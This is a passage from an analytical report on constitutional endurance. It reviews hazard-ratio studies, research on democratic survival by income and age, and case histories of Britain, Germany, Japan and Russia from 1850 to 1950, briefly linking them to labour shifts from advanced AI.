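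Latin American presidents have made all of these choices over term limits. Like Chávez, Alberto Fujimori of Peru faced a legislature that would not amend the constitution, and he oversaw its replacement in 1993. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments that let them run again. Mexico's 1917 constitution has kept presidents to one term, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to its great legitimacy. Luck also helped, because Mexico's Congress relaxed the limit in the 1920s so that Álvaro Obregón could return, and he won the 1928 election but was assassinated before he took office.

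### What the statistical model found

To test this account, Elkins and colleagues estimated how much each of about two dozen conditions changes the yearly risk that a constitution ends, with the other conditions held equal. They report the results as *hazard ratios*. A ratio of 2 means that a condition is associated with double the risk, 0.5 with half the risk, and 1 with no difference.

| Condition | Hazard ratio | What the ratio compares |
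|---|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 | The year of a coup and the next two years with other years |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | The year of a defeat with other years |
| Shift towards autocracy | 1.09 | Each point lost on the Polity scale |
| Shift towards democracy | 1.02 (could be chance) | Each point gained |
| New constitutions nearby | 1.12 | Each one among neighbouring states in the last five years |
| Ethnic diversity | 1.96 | The most diverse population possible with the least |
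| Drafted under or soon after foreign occupation | 1.04 (could be chance) | With other constitutions |
| Ease of amendment | 0.05 | The easiest rules with the hardest |
| Constitutional review by a court | 0.57 | Constitutions that provide for it with those that don't |
| Length of text | 0.26 | The longest text with the shortest |

If the usual risk of a constitution ending is 3.6 percent a year, a coup raises it to about 8 percent for three years. The chance that the constitution ends in that time rises from 10 percent to 22 percent, so most constitutions outlast a coup. Elkins and colleagues likewise say in their conclusion that over half of constitutions survive major shocks, but they give no figures to support this.

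The ratio for defeat in war is probably too low. It includes defeats in armed disputes between states, many of them much smaller than wars, and covers only the year of the defeat. Japan surrendered in 1945 and adopted its new constitution in 1946, so the ratio doesn't link even this well-known change to the defeat.

The model's results for regime change are harder to reconcile with the simple counts, in which new constitutions came with transitions to democracy more often than with transitions to authoritarian rule. In the model, a ten-point drop in the Polity score raises the risk that a constitution ends about 2.4 times, while a move to democracy has no clear effect. Perhaps the model attributes endings that came with democratization to other conditions, such as unrest, but the paper doesn't settle this.

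Ease of amendment has by far the largest effect of any design choice on how long a constitution lasts. Elkins and colleagues compared rules that implied an 18 percent chance of an amendment in a given year with rules that implied a 1 percent chance. A constitution with the easier rules had a 70 percent chance of reaching age fifty, compared with 13 percent for one with the stricter rules. This implies that the easily amended constitution's risk of ending each year is about a sixth of the other's.

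Constitutional review is the power of a court to judge laws against the constitution. If half of the constitutions without it last 18 years, a ratio of 0.57 implies that about two thirds of those with it do. Elkins and colleagues count review as a source of flexibility, because judges can reinterpret an old text to suit new conditions. But a court may also help a constitution last by stopping a ruler from breaking it. The model can't be used to separate these two effects, which have nearly opposite implications for anyone relying on legal protection, because reinterpretation can weaken a protection that enforcement would preserve.

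Elkins and colleagues report that ratification by referendum or by an elected convention went with longer life only in democracies. Their figures support this less clearly. The ratio for public ratification is 1.41 in a country with a Polity score of zero, and each extra point multiplies it by 0.91, so ratification starts to help at a score of about four. On the usual Polity scale, from −10 to 10, a country with that score is somewhat short of democracy, but on the scale they describe, from 0 to 20, it is a fairly harsh autocracy. The 0.91 is also only weakly significant, so the safest conclusion is that a referendum under a dictator is no sign of a durable constitution.

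Constitutions with more words lasted slightly longer, which surprised Elkins and colleagues, who had expected detailed texts to be harder to adapt. The effect looks large at a ratio of 0.26 because that ratio compares the longest texts with the shortest. If the scale runs up to India's 115,000 words, an extra 10,000 words lowers a constitution's yearly risk of ending by about 11 percent.

Two years later, *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of a book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), listed detail, flexibility and inclusion as things that help a constitution last. A detailed text may well make breaches easier to spot. But Elkins and his colleagues adopted this view of detail after their results came out opposite to their prediction, so the same data can't be used to test it. By their own theory, the United States Constitution, which is short and very hard to amend, should have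 ended long ago. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who was smoking at 118 and lived to 122.

### Does easy amendment keep a constitution alive?

The gap between 70 and 13 percent is the most striking result in this research, and the one a drafter could most easily act on. The most serious of several objections to it is about what counts as the end of a constitution. If the amendment procedure is easy, a government that wants an almost entirely new constitution can get one by amendment, and the old one still counts as having survived. South Korea's military rulers did this twice. Flexible constitutions should therefore last longer in the data even if flexibility does nothing to protect the political order.

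Ease of amendment is also hard to measure. It isn't obvious whether a two-thirds vote in one chamber is harder to get than a simple majority in two chambers plus a referendum. Elkins and colleagues estimated how often countries with each kind of rule amended their constitutions, allowing for wealth, unrest and other conditions. They then calculated the amendment rate that each set of rules would produce in an otherwise average country. This is a reasonable way to compare rules, but if politicians in some countries simply prefer amending to replacing, and those countries tend to have similar rules, the estimated effect of the rules will include the effect of that preference.

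Elkins and colleagues didn't adjust their margins of error for the fact that ease of amendment is itself an estimate, so its effect looks more certain than it is. They also filled gaps in the data with the average for the year, which they warn makes weak results look stronger. This may also distort the results, because the countries with missing figures were often poor and unstable. Giving such a country average wealth hides part of the reason its constitutions failed, and can make their text seem more responsible than it was.

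Stable countries may choose different amendment rules from unstable ones. Politicians who trust each other can accept a rule like Brazil's, which requires three fifths of legislators in two votes. Groups that fear each other will insist on stricter rules. If so, rigid constitutions would fail more often because of that fear, and loosening the rules would not help.

Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015), in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, give some support to this worry. They added geography, historical legacies, and ethnic, linguistic and genetic diversity to the model of Elkins and colleagues. All of these helped to predict failure even after allowing for design and current conditions. The original model therefore left out some old differences between countries, which could have influenced both the rules they chose and how long their constitutions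 lasted. This study is the nearest thing to a replication, but it extends the original model rather than starting afresh with different data.

Two of the three original researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, later questioned whether amendment rules affect even how often constitutions are amended. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that a country's *amendment culture*, its shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, predicts constitutional change better than its rules do. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

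That measure misleadingly suggests that the United States has a culture of never amending its constitution. As *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, the country's previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended. This reflects a strict rule rather than reluctance to amend. The Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, and several attempts failed because one or two states refused.

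The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021) that including the past amendment rate in a model hides the effect of the present amendment rules. Countries often carry these rules over into a new constitution, so the past rate already reflects them. He also criticizes the earlier index by Elkins and colleagues for mixing amendment frequency into a measure of the amendment rules.

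Tsebelis built an index of how strict the amendment rules were in 94 democracies, using the rules alone, and gave important amendments more weight than trivial ones. Countries with strict rules made few important amendments, while those with lenient rules varied widely, since a legislature doesn't have to use an easy procedure. An ordinary regression is designed to detect a steady rise or fall, so it can easily miss this pattern.

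A society's attitudes may still affect how often it amends its constitution. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, a study of up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries, measured culture with surveys instead of past amendments. More individualistic societies, and those more comfortable with uncertainty, amended more often. Once the study included these traits, the amendment rate under the previous constitution no longer did much to predict the rate under the current one.

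Tsebelis has the stronger case that rules affect how often constitutions are amended, at least in democracies. The explanation Elkins and colleagues gave for their result is therefore still possible, because easy rules can only save a constitution if they make amendments more likely. But Tsebelis studied how often countries amend their constitutions, not how long those constitutions last. Flexibility probably does help constitutions last longer, but the size of the effect is unknown, and the gap between 70 and 13 percent is more likely to overstate it than to understate it.

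### Rich democracies and poor ones

Researchers who study democracies look at whether elected government survives, which is closer to what matters for people relying on the law. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, measuring income per person in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Democracies that fell | Chance of falling each year |
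|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina's, where income per person in 1975 was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, or roughly $18,000 in today's dollars. Above that income, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years, and none fell. Przeworski and Limongi conclude that such democracies could be expected to last forever.

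That goes too far. If the risk of failure were 0.4 percent a year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 736 years, and about a third of democracies would fail within a century. Democracies have also since failed in countries richer than Argentina had been. Thailand's army overthrew an elected government in 2006, when the country was somewhat above Argentina's old income level. The Varieties of Democracy project, which rates governments worldwide, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in 2020, after a decade in which its elected government weakened the checks on its own power.

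Recessions are dangerous mainly for poor democracies. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies fell at a rate of 5.2 percent a year after incomes dropped and 1.6 percent after they grew. Where income per person was below $2,000, the rate after a drop was about 11 percent. Above $6,055, democracies went through a combined 252 years of falling incomes and none collapsed. Fast growth was harmless, although several well-known political scientists had expected it to cause extremism.

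Przeworski and Limongi suggest that wealth makes a fight for power less worthwhile. Seizing all of a rich country's income brings in a lot of money, but an extra dollar means less to people who already live comfortably. The fighting also destroys factories and roads, and a rich country takes longer to recover. Richer populations also have more schooling, but Przeworski and Limongi found that income still had a strong effect after they allowed for this.

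Another explanation is that a complex economy can't run on orders. Skilled workers know things their rulers don't, and they have to cooperate willingly, which gives them some power. People usually use this to explain how dictatorships fall, but Przeworski and Limongi found little support for it there. Dictatorships fell more often as incomes rose to about $6,000, but became more stable again beyond that. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships grew for long enough to become fairly rich, and those that fell did so at widely different incomes. Singapore's was still in place in 1990 at an income of $11,698, nearly twice that of Argentina's failed democracy.

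A modern economy doesn't reliably force a ruler to share power, though rich countries that already share it seem to keep doing so. Rulers' need for skilled workers may therefore help people defend the rights they have, but may not be enough to win them new ones.

Treisman checked the effect of income over a longer period and with several definitions of democracy. On the Polity measure, doubling income per person was associated with about a one-third lower risk of breakdown. Higher growth also lowered the risk, while presidential systems and income inequality made no clear difference. The effect of income became unclear when he added a measure of state capacity, because rich countries nearly always have capable states. Aleman and Yang likewise found that development was the best guarantee of a democracy's survival and that political institutions mattered less.

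*Level of Development and Democracy*, which covers Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that income was a much weaker guide to whether democracy lasted there than elsewhere, since it survived in some poor countries and failed in some richer ones. Argentina accounts for much of this. Treisman reanalysed a later study of the region that had found no effect of income, and the effect appeared once he left out Argentina and Uruguay.

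It is less certain that income itself protects democracy. When economists compare each country only with its own past, the link between income and democracy largely disappears. This suggests older differences, such as how a country was colonized, made some countries both rich and democratic. If so, a democracy in a rich country would still be likely to last, but getting richer would not make a fragile democracy safe.

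### Age and the habit of losing

Old democracies fail less often than young ones, but this may be only because the weak ones have already failed. In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, the political scientist Milan Svolik tried to distinguish democracies that had become secure from those that had merely been lucky so far. Richer democracies were more likely to become secure. Among democracies that were not yet secure, income made no difference to when they fell, and only recessions raised the risk.

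In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik looked for an age at which the risk to a democracy drops sharply and stays low. He found such a drop for coups, which Treisman places at about twenty years, but not for takeovers by elected leaders. If Svolik is right, a country's long democratic history is good evidence that its army won't stage a coup, but very little evidence that its next president won't seize power.

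Treisman's own results are more reassuring, since longer experience of democracy went with fewer takeovers by incumbents on both the Polity and Freedom House measures. He and Svolik may disagree because Svolik's method is suited to finding a sudden drop in risk and could miss a slow decline over many decades. Either way, the evidence that democracies become safer with age is stronger for coups than for takeovers by incumbents, and coups are now the less common way for democracies to end.

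Peaceful handovers of power might be a better sign than age. A party that has lost office and later won it back has reason to think that losing isn't permanent. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, proposed in 1991 that a democracy is secure once the winners of its first election have lost a later one and handed over power, and their successors have done the same. His test is easy to apply, but some of its results are strange. One party governed Botswana from independence in 1966 until 2024, so the country would have failed the test for 58 years. Yet when the party lost, it handed over power within days.

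There is little statistical evidence on handovers of power. Przeworski's research group generally classed a country as a dictatorship if its long-ruling party had never lost an election, so their data can't fairly show whether a ruling party's defeat makes democracy safer. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, found that competition between parties tends to sustain itself, even in poorer countries and against determined demagogues.

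Elkins and colleagues found that a constitution's risk of ending was 17 percent lower in the year of a change of leader and the two years after it, though they had expected it to be higher. The result is only weakly significant in their full model, and it includes handovers between allies. Still, it fits the idea that constitutions last longer where leaders regularly leave office.

Treisman found that earlier breakdowns greatly increased the risk of another on the Polity measure but made almost no difference on Freedom House's, which covers only the years since 1972.

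Public support for democracy is a poor guide to whether a constitution will last. If constitutions hold because people expect each other to defend them, falling support should be an early warning. Christopher Claassen, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, combined surveys from many countries and found that falling support tended to come before a decline in democracy. When Treisman split the data, the link held in countries with elections but weak legal protections and disappeared in those with strong ones. In Poland, Hungary and the United States, support rose while the quality of democracy fell, possibly because people value democracy more when they see it under threat. Surveys also measure what people want, while the theory depends on whether they expect others to act.

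### What a drafter can't write down

Elkins and colleagues divide the influences on a constitution's life into design choices and conditions outside the designers' control. Drafters can choose the amendment rule, give a court the power of review, hold a referendum and decide how much detail to include. All of these went with longer life in at least some countries, but this evidence is about whether texts survive, and nobody has shown that the same choices make rulers more likely to obey them. Easy amendment could even weaken the limits on rulers, as it did when Chávez removed his term limit.

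Most of the better predictors of democratic survival are inherited. Income, years of democratic experience and ethnic diversity change slowly, if at all, and geography and colonial history are fixed. A bad amendment rule is therefore unlikely to quickly undo the advantages of a rich, old democracy. Those advantages would be less reassuring if they worked only because of something else that could change faster.

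Constitutions may last longer when rulers depend more on people's work, taxes and military service. People who can withhold these can impose the costs that, according to Alberts and colleagues, keep each side to the bargain. None of these statistical studies measures that power directly. The evidence that it matters comes mostly from histories such as Venice's, where ordinary people lost power as the great families gained control.

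Oil provides the closest thing to a statistical test of whether a ruler's dependence on citizens matters. As Treisman explains, a ruler with plenty of oil money doesn't need to bargain with citizens over taxes and can use the money to buy support or pay for repression. On the Freedom House measure, doubling a democracy's oil and gas income per person was associated with a roughly 23 percent higher risk of breakdown. The other measures of democracy showed no clear effect, perhaps because they cover decades before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept more of the profits. This modestly supports the idea that dependence matters, but oil states also differ from other countries in many other ways.

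Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil, which limits how far their finding about income and democratic survival applies. In the rich democracies that survived in their data, most income came from people's work, and governments relied largely on taxing it. We therefore can't infer from their record whether wealth would protect a democracy whose rulers no longer needed that work.

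## How constitutional orders fared through industrialization and world war

Within a few generations, industrialization and the two world wars changed whose work and obedience rulers needed. They are better evidence of what happens after such a change than the survival of rich democracies since 1950, from which we can learn little about it. Of 16 European and North American states that were independent in 1850, only three reached 1950 without a revolution, coup, conquest or civil war. War did more damage than economic change. Britain's constitutional order survived, although the landowners who had run it lost most of their power.

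### What makes a transition radical

A *radical transition* is a change, within a few generations, in who produces a country's wealth, who can use force and whose cooperation its rulers need. If constitutions last because powerful groups find it worthwhile to obey them, a change in which groups are powerful should strain constitutions more than anything else does.

As countries industrialized, governments that had once ruled mainly through landowners came to need miners, railway workers and conscripts. Farming employed about a third of British workers in 1801 and less than a tenth in 1911. Railways and factory-made weapons let states raise armies of millions, and about 65 million men served in the First World War.

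Other upheavals are weaker precedents for advanced AI. Gunpowder changed who could use force, but only over centuries, while most people went on farming. Decolonization replaced rulers quickly but did not by itself change how people made a living.

Industrialization gave groups decades to renegotiate their position, whereas a war could change the balance of power in months. The shifting-power model implies that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. If that is right, war should have ended more constitutional orders than industrialization did.

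### Sixteen states from 1850 to 1950

WeSIS's *Country codes*, part of a University of Bremen database on social policy, lists when each state was independent and who occupied it. It mostly follows the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024). For years before 1920, the codebook counts a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. This rule works badly outside Europe and the Americas. Japan, for example, enters the WeSIS list only in 1860, though it had governed itself for centuries.

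These lists show foreign occupations but not coups, revolutions or civil wars, so they don't permit a full count. The table therefore covers only the United States and the European states that met the rule in 1850, excluding the smaller German and Italian ones. It includes the Austrian Empire, although WeSIS starts its entry for Austria-Hungary in 1867. Failed coups don't count as disqualifying breaks, and the table gives only one break for each state, though several had more.

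| State in 1850 | Break before 1950 |
|---|---|
| Britain | None, if the Irish war of 1919–21 doesn't count |
| Sweden | None |
| Switzerland | None |
| Belgium | German occupation, 1914–18 and 1940–45 |
| Denmark | German occupation, 1940–45 |
| Netherlands | German occupation, 1940–45 |
| United States | Civil war, 1861–65 |
| France | Coup, 1851 |
| Greece | Revolt that deposed the king, 1862 |
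| Spain | Revolution, 1868 |
| Ottoman Empire | Revolution, 1908 |
| Portugal | Revolution, 1910 |
| Russia | Revolution, 1917 |
| Austria | Revolution and break-up, 1918 |
| Prussia, later Germany | Revolution, 1918 |
| Sardinia, later Italy | Fascist seizure of power, 1922 |

Whether Britain passes is debatable. The guerrilla war in Ireland killed more than 2,000 people, and most of the island then left the United Kingdom. The American Civil War was far larger, but it was also a war over secession, so a strict reader might exclude Britain too, leaving only Sweden and Switzerland.

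Under a more generous rule, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States would also pass, because they returned to their old constitutions afterwards. That would bring the total to seven of 16. But a constitution restored after five years can return too late to protect people. By the time constitutional government returned to the Netherlands in 1945, the occupiers had taken the property of Dutch Jews and murdered about three quarters of them.

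The 16 outcomes aren't independent. Germany invaded Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium within five weeks in 1940, so three of the failures had much the same cause. Sweden and Switzerland stayed neutral in both world wars, and the sea protected Britain. Geography and luck helped these three states, and good constitutions may have helped too.

Adding more states makes the record look worse. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) lists 18 smaller German and Italian states that existed in 1850. Unification absorbed all of them by 1871, and the German ones that kept their governments inside the new empire went through the revolution of 1918. By WeSIS's dates, ten Latin American states were independent in 1850, and every one had a coup, revolution or civil war over the next hundred years. With both groups included, three of 44 states pass.

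### The quiet decades before 1914

Djuve and colleagues recorded more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the rules, written or not, that are essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. This is close to what this report means by a constitutional order, but their threshold for a change is low. They treat extending the vote from men to women as a change of regime, and they count seven regimes in Sweden since 1789.

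About 20 percent of the world's regimes ended in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and nearly as many ended in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1 to 5 percent ended each year. Djuve and colleagues also used a statistical model to find lasting shifts in this rate, and dated the start of the next turbulent period to 1913.

Industry grew very fast in Germany, Russia and Japan during those quiet decades. If economic change by itself usually broke constitutional orders, we should see more breakdowns then. The effects could have come later, and industrial economies made the world wars far more destructive than earlier wars. The worldwide rate also includes many colonies and farming countries. Still, the timing suggests that constitutional orders could generally cope with industrialization until a major war came.

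Wealth seems to have done little to protect regimes from breakdown in war. Djuve and colleagues found that popular uprisings ended regimes more often in poor countries, but found no clear link between income and breakdowns caused by wars between states. Rich democracies may therefore have lasted partly because foreign armies have rarely invaded them since 1945.

### Britain from 1832 to 1928

In 1830 landowners dominated both houses of the British Parliament. Over the next century Parliament extended the vote in five large steps, each by an ordinary act. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) gives figures for the earlier steps.

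| Year | Main groups that gained the vote | Electorate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class men | 813,000 |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | 2.5 million |
| 1884 | Many working men in the countryside | Over 5 million |
| 1918 | Nearly all other men over 21, and most women over 30 | 21 million |
| 1928 | All other women over 21 | 29 million |

Britain's early electoral reforms had limited effects. After the 1832 Reform Act, some 23 million people still couldn't vote, and 123 constituencies had fewer than 1,000 voters each. Landlords could also see how their tenants voted until Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

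Landowners kept a veto through the House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The Liberal government called two elections in 1910 and stayed in office after both with Irish and Labour support. King George V had privately agreed to appoint hundreds of new lords if the existing ones kept resisting. In August 1911 the Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. Under the act, they could delay most bills for only about two years and budgets for only a month.

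Britain's constitutional order adapted peacefully when the Lords gave up their veto under a lawful threat, but it came close to failing soon afterwards. The Lords could now only delay a bill for Irish self-government. Opponents in Ulster formed a private army of about 100,000 men, and leading Conservatives supported them. In March 1914 dozens of British officers said they would rather leave the army than march against Ulster. War broke out that August and postponed the confrontation.

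Landowners lost a great deal in these decades, though much of the loss came from the market. In the 1870s roughly 7,000 people owned about four fifths of the land in the British Isles. Cheap American grain then cut the rents that tenants could pay. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent and had raised that rate to 40 percent by 1919. Many families sold land after the First World War. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that a quarter of England changed hands in four years, although later researchers think the figure was much smaller.

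Landowners also kept a great deal. Parliament didn't confiscate their estates. In Ireland it lent tenants the money to buy farms and, from 1903, paid landlords a 12 percent bonus for selling. Aristocratic families could move the proceeds into shares, and most hereditary lords kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999. They kept their property rights, but people their grandfathers had barred from voting now influenced the tax rate. Total taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927.

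### Why elites gave up votes

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the British elite extended the vote because it feared revolution and the poor would not have believed a promise of anything less. The poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The rich can offer them money then, but have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. Votes are harder to take back, so they work as a commitment to future payments.

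Suppose the average income is 100 a year and a poor household earns 50. The highest tax that people won't avoid is 40 percent, and the government shares the revenue equally. At that rate the household keeps 30 of its own income and receives 40, for a total of 70. A revolution would destroy much wealth but still leave the household with 60 a year. If poor people have the vote, they choose the 40 percent tax every year, so they prefer voting to revolution.

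If the rich keep power, they pay only in years when a revolution is possible. We assume that the household values each year at 90 percent of the one before. If a revolution is possible in one year out of ten, an offer of full payments in those years is worth about 54 a year on average. The household would rather revolt, so the rich have to extend the vote. If a revolution is possible in six years out of ten, the same offer is worth about 63, and the rich can keep power by paying. In this example, payments are enough to prevent a revolt only if one is possible in at least about 44 percent of years.

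In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, well-organized workers are less likely to get the vote than poorly organized ones, because the rich expect to face them again and can credibly promise to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

Several British episodes fit the theory. Riots spread through the English countryside in 1830, and Prime Minister Earl Grey defended his reform the next year by saying "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s, when the country was calmer, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote, but the Commons saw no need. Parliament extended it in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park.

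Grey's words are weaker evidence than they seem, because he was trying to persuade frightened landowners and would have said something similar whatever his own reasons. The 1832 act also fits the simplest version of the model badly. Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the vote to only some people has no value as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters, and in 1832 they were far from a majority. They say a version with a middle class could explain gradual reform, but that version is harder to prove wrong.

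Other historians, including Gertrude Himmelfarb, stress competition between parties. In 1866 the Conservatives helped defeat a modest Liberal reform bill. A year later their leader in the Commons, Benjamin Disraeli, passed a more radical one, perhaps hoping that grateful new voters would support him. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that his act increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns but by only 45 percent in the counties, where Conservatives were strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. This makes it unlikely that Disraeli was simply seeking votes, but he may have wanted a victory in Parliament and misjudged the voters.

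Some of the elite may also have wanted reform for its own sake. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that politicians could win over a small electorate by handing out favors, but with more voters they had to offer things that benefited everyone, such as clean water. Many wealthy people in filthy Victorian cities wanted clean water too. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered for women's suffrage, because it did little to redistribute money from rich to poor.

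Fear of unrest probably explains the timing of several reforms, but not all of their content. The theory also assumes that the right to vote is permanent once granted, which it was not in France. French men gained universal suffrage after the revolution of 1848, parliament took the vote from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon carried out his coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) allow for such reversals in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, arguing that a very unequal society is less likely to stay democratic because its rich have more to gain from a coup.

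The effect on inequality is also uncertain. In England and Wales, the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901, as the theory would suggest. But Acemoglu and Robinson, with two co-authors, later concluded that democracy can push inequality either way, so losing control of the government need not ruin the rich.

### Imperial Germany

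The German Empire of 1871 gave every man over 25 a vote for its parliament, the Reichstag, well before Britain did. But the emperor chose the chancellor and commanded the army. Prussia, the largest state, weighted votes for its own parliament by how much tax each man paid. In 1908 the Social Democrats won about 24 percent of the Prussian vote but only seven of 443 seats.

Germany became Europe's leading industrial power under this system. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck banned socialist organizations in 1878 and introduced sickness insurance in 1883, followed by accident insurance and pensions. The Social Democrats kept growing and by 1912 were the largest party in the Reichstag. They still had no control over the government, but the empire was not paralysed. In 1913 they helped pass a one-off wealth tax to pay for a bigger army.

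Germany's imperial constitutional order survived four decades of very rapid economic change and ended in the fifth year of a war. By late 1916 the generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff had more power than the chancellor. The emperor promised to reform Prussian voting in 1917, but conservatives in the Prussian parliament blocked the reform for more than a year. The government made the chancellor answerable to the Reichstag only in October 1918, when the army had lost. Sailors mutinied within days, and the emperor lost his throne on 9 November.

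Military defeat was the immediate cause of the collapse, but Germany's constitution made it more likely. It gave vetoes to the people who could have shared power peacefully, which let them refuse until they had little left to offer. It also left civilians too weak to overrule the generals and seek peace earlier. We can't know whether Germany would have followed Britain's path without the war. The Social Democrats were moderate enough to make that plausible, but the stubbornness of the Prussian conservatives makes it doubtful.

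Most private property in Germany survived the revolution. In a 1926 referendum, 14.5 million Germans voted to take the former princes' estates without compensation, but the measure failed because it needed about 20 million votes. People who had lent money to the state, including by buying war bonds, did far worse than people who owned farms, because the inflation of 1923 made their bonds worthless.

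### Meiji Japan

Japan's radical transition began before it had a constitution. After 1868, the leaders who governed in the name of the Meiji emperor introduced conscription, abolished the privileges of the samurai (the hereditary warrior class), and replaced their incomes with government bonds. In 1877 a conscript army defeated a large samurai revolt. Elkins and colleagues describe the constitution of 1889 as a rearguard action that consolidated authoritarian rule against demands for democracy.

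Japan's Meiji constitution proved flexible enough for the elite to let more people into politics while limiting what they could change. Only about 1 percent of the population could vote in 1890, but parliament gave the vote to all men over 25 in 1925, and party leaders headed most governments between 1918 and 1932. In 1925 parliament also made it a crime to join a group that sought to abolish private property.

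The fatal weakness of Japan's Meiji constitution was that the armed forces answered to the emperor and not to the cabinet. For much of the period only a serving officer could be army or navy minister, so the army could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister. In 1931 army officers in Manchuria started a war there without the cabinet's approval. The next year naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, and party governments ended.

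Economic hardship contributed to Japan's loss of control over its army, because the depression after 1929 ruined many of the farming families that soldiers came from, but other countries had depressions and kept control of their armies. Constitutional design did the most to weaken Japan's constitutional order, and war then ended it. The United States occupied the country from 1945 to 1952. The constitution of 1946 was formally an amendment of the old one, although few people would call it the same order.

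Japanese landlords still owned their land on paper when the occupation began. Under a land reform, the government bought about a third of the country's farmland from them and sold it to tenants. It paid the landlords compensation, as the law required, but at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless.

### Late Imperial Russia

Russia lost a war with Japan in 1905, and strikes and mutinies that year forced Tsar Nicholas II to accept an elected parliament, the Duma. The Fundamental Laws of 1906 required the Duma's consent for new laws. They allowed the tsar to issue decrees while it wasn't sitting, but expressly barred him from using such decrees to change the election law. He dissolved the first Duma after ten weeks. In June 1907 he dissolved the second and changed the election law by decree anyway, giving landowners about half of the electors who chose the deputies.

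By any strict definition, this order broke down after about a year. The economy explains little of the breakdown, since industry was recovering and then grew quickly until 1914. The tsar had agreed to limits under threat and broke them once the threat had passed, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for promises to people without power. But he had conceded votes as well as money, and while he controlled the army he could take back the votes just as easily.

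The Duma continued in its weaker form until the revolution of 1917. During the First World War, Russia mobilized about 15 million men, and the railways struggled to supply both the army and the cities. In March 1917 women in the capital protested over bread, strikers joined them, and after several days the soldiers sent to stop them mutinied. The tsar abdicated within the week. Historians disagree about whether Russia would have had a revolution without the war, because strikes had been spreading again since 1912. But the revolutions of 1905 and 1917 both began during wars that were going badly for Russia.

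Russian landowners fared worst of all the elites discussed here. The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917 and abolished private ownership of land the next day, without compensation. In 1918 they cancelled the tsarist state's debts and adopted a constitution that denied the vote to people who lived on profits or rents.

### When ordinary people were needed

Britain and Sweden extended political rights as the state came to depend more on ordinary people's labour and military service. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and suffrage campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". A Conservative government's reform, which took effect in 1909, gave nearly all men the vote for one chamber of parliament, but weighted voting kept Conservatives in control of the other. They gave way there in November 1918, amid large protests and revolution in neighbouring Germany. Britain's 1918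 suffrage act let servicemen vote at 19, two years earlier than other men, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

The connection with military service is loose. Parliament passed the first three British reforms when the army was a small volunteer force. In 1918 it refused the vote to women under 30, who had done much of the work in wartime munitions factories. Germany, Japan and Russia also had conscript armies and a growing need for industrial workers, but their constitutional orders still failed. Being needed let people put pressure on rulers, but it couldn't make those rulers share power in time. In Germany and Russia, the sailors and soldiers the state depended on brought it down.

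None of the 16 states extended rights to most people while the value of their labour was falling, as it might if AI systems did most work. The nearest example is a single trade, hand-loom weaving in Britain. It had roughly 240,000 workers in the 1820s, and power looms were destroying their wages. Parliament refused their repeated petitions for a minimum wage. Most of them couldn't vote, and their work was no longer scarce enough for a strike to do much harm. By the time Parliament gave working men in the towns the vote in 1867, the trade had almost disappeared.

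## How far the record can be turned into a probability

Estimates of the yearly risk to the American constitution run from about 1 in 28 to less than 1 in a million, depending mostly on which past cases we compare the country with. The record supports a risk below about 1 percent a year for rich, long-established democracies in conditions like those since 1945, but not the lowest published estimates, which come from extending a curve far beyond any country that has failed. The record is also a poor guide to a decade of much faster change.

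### Choosing the past cases

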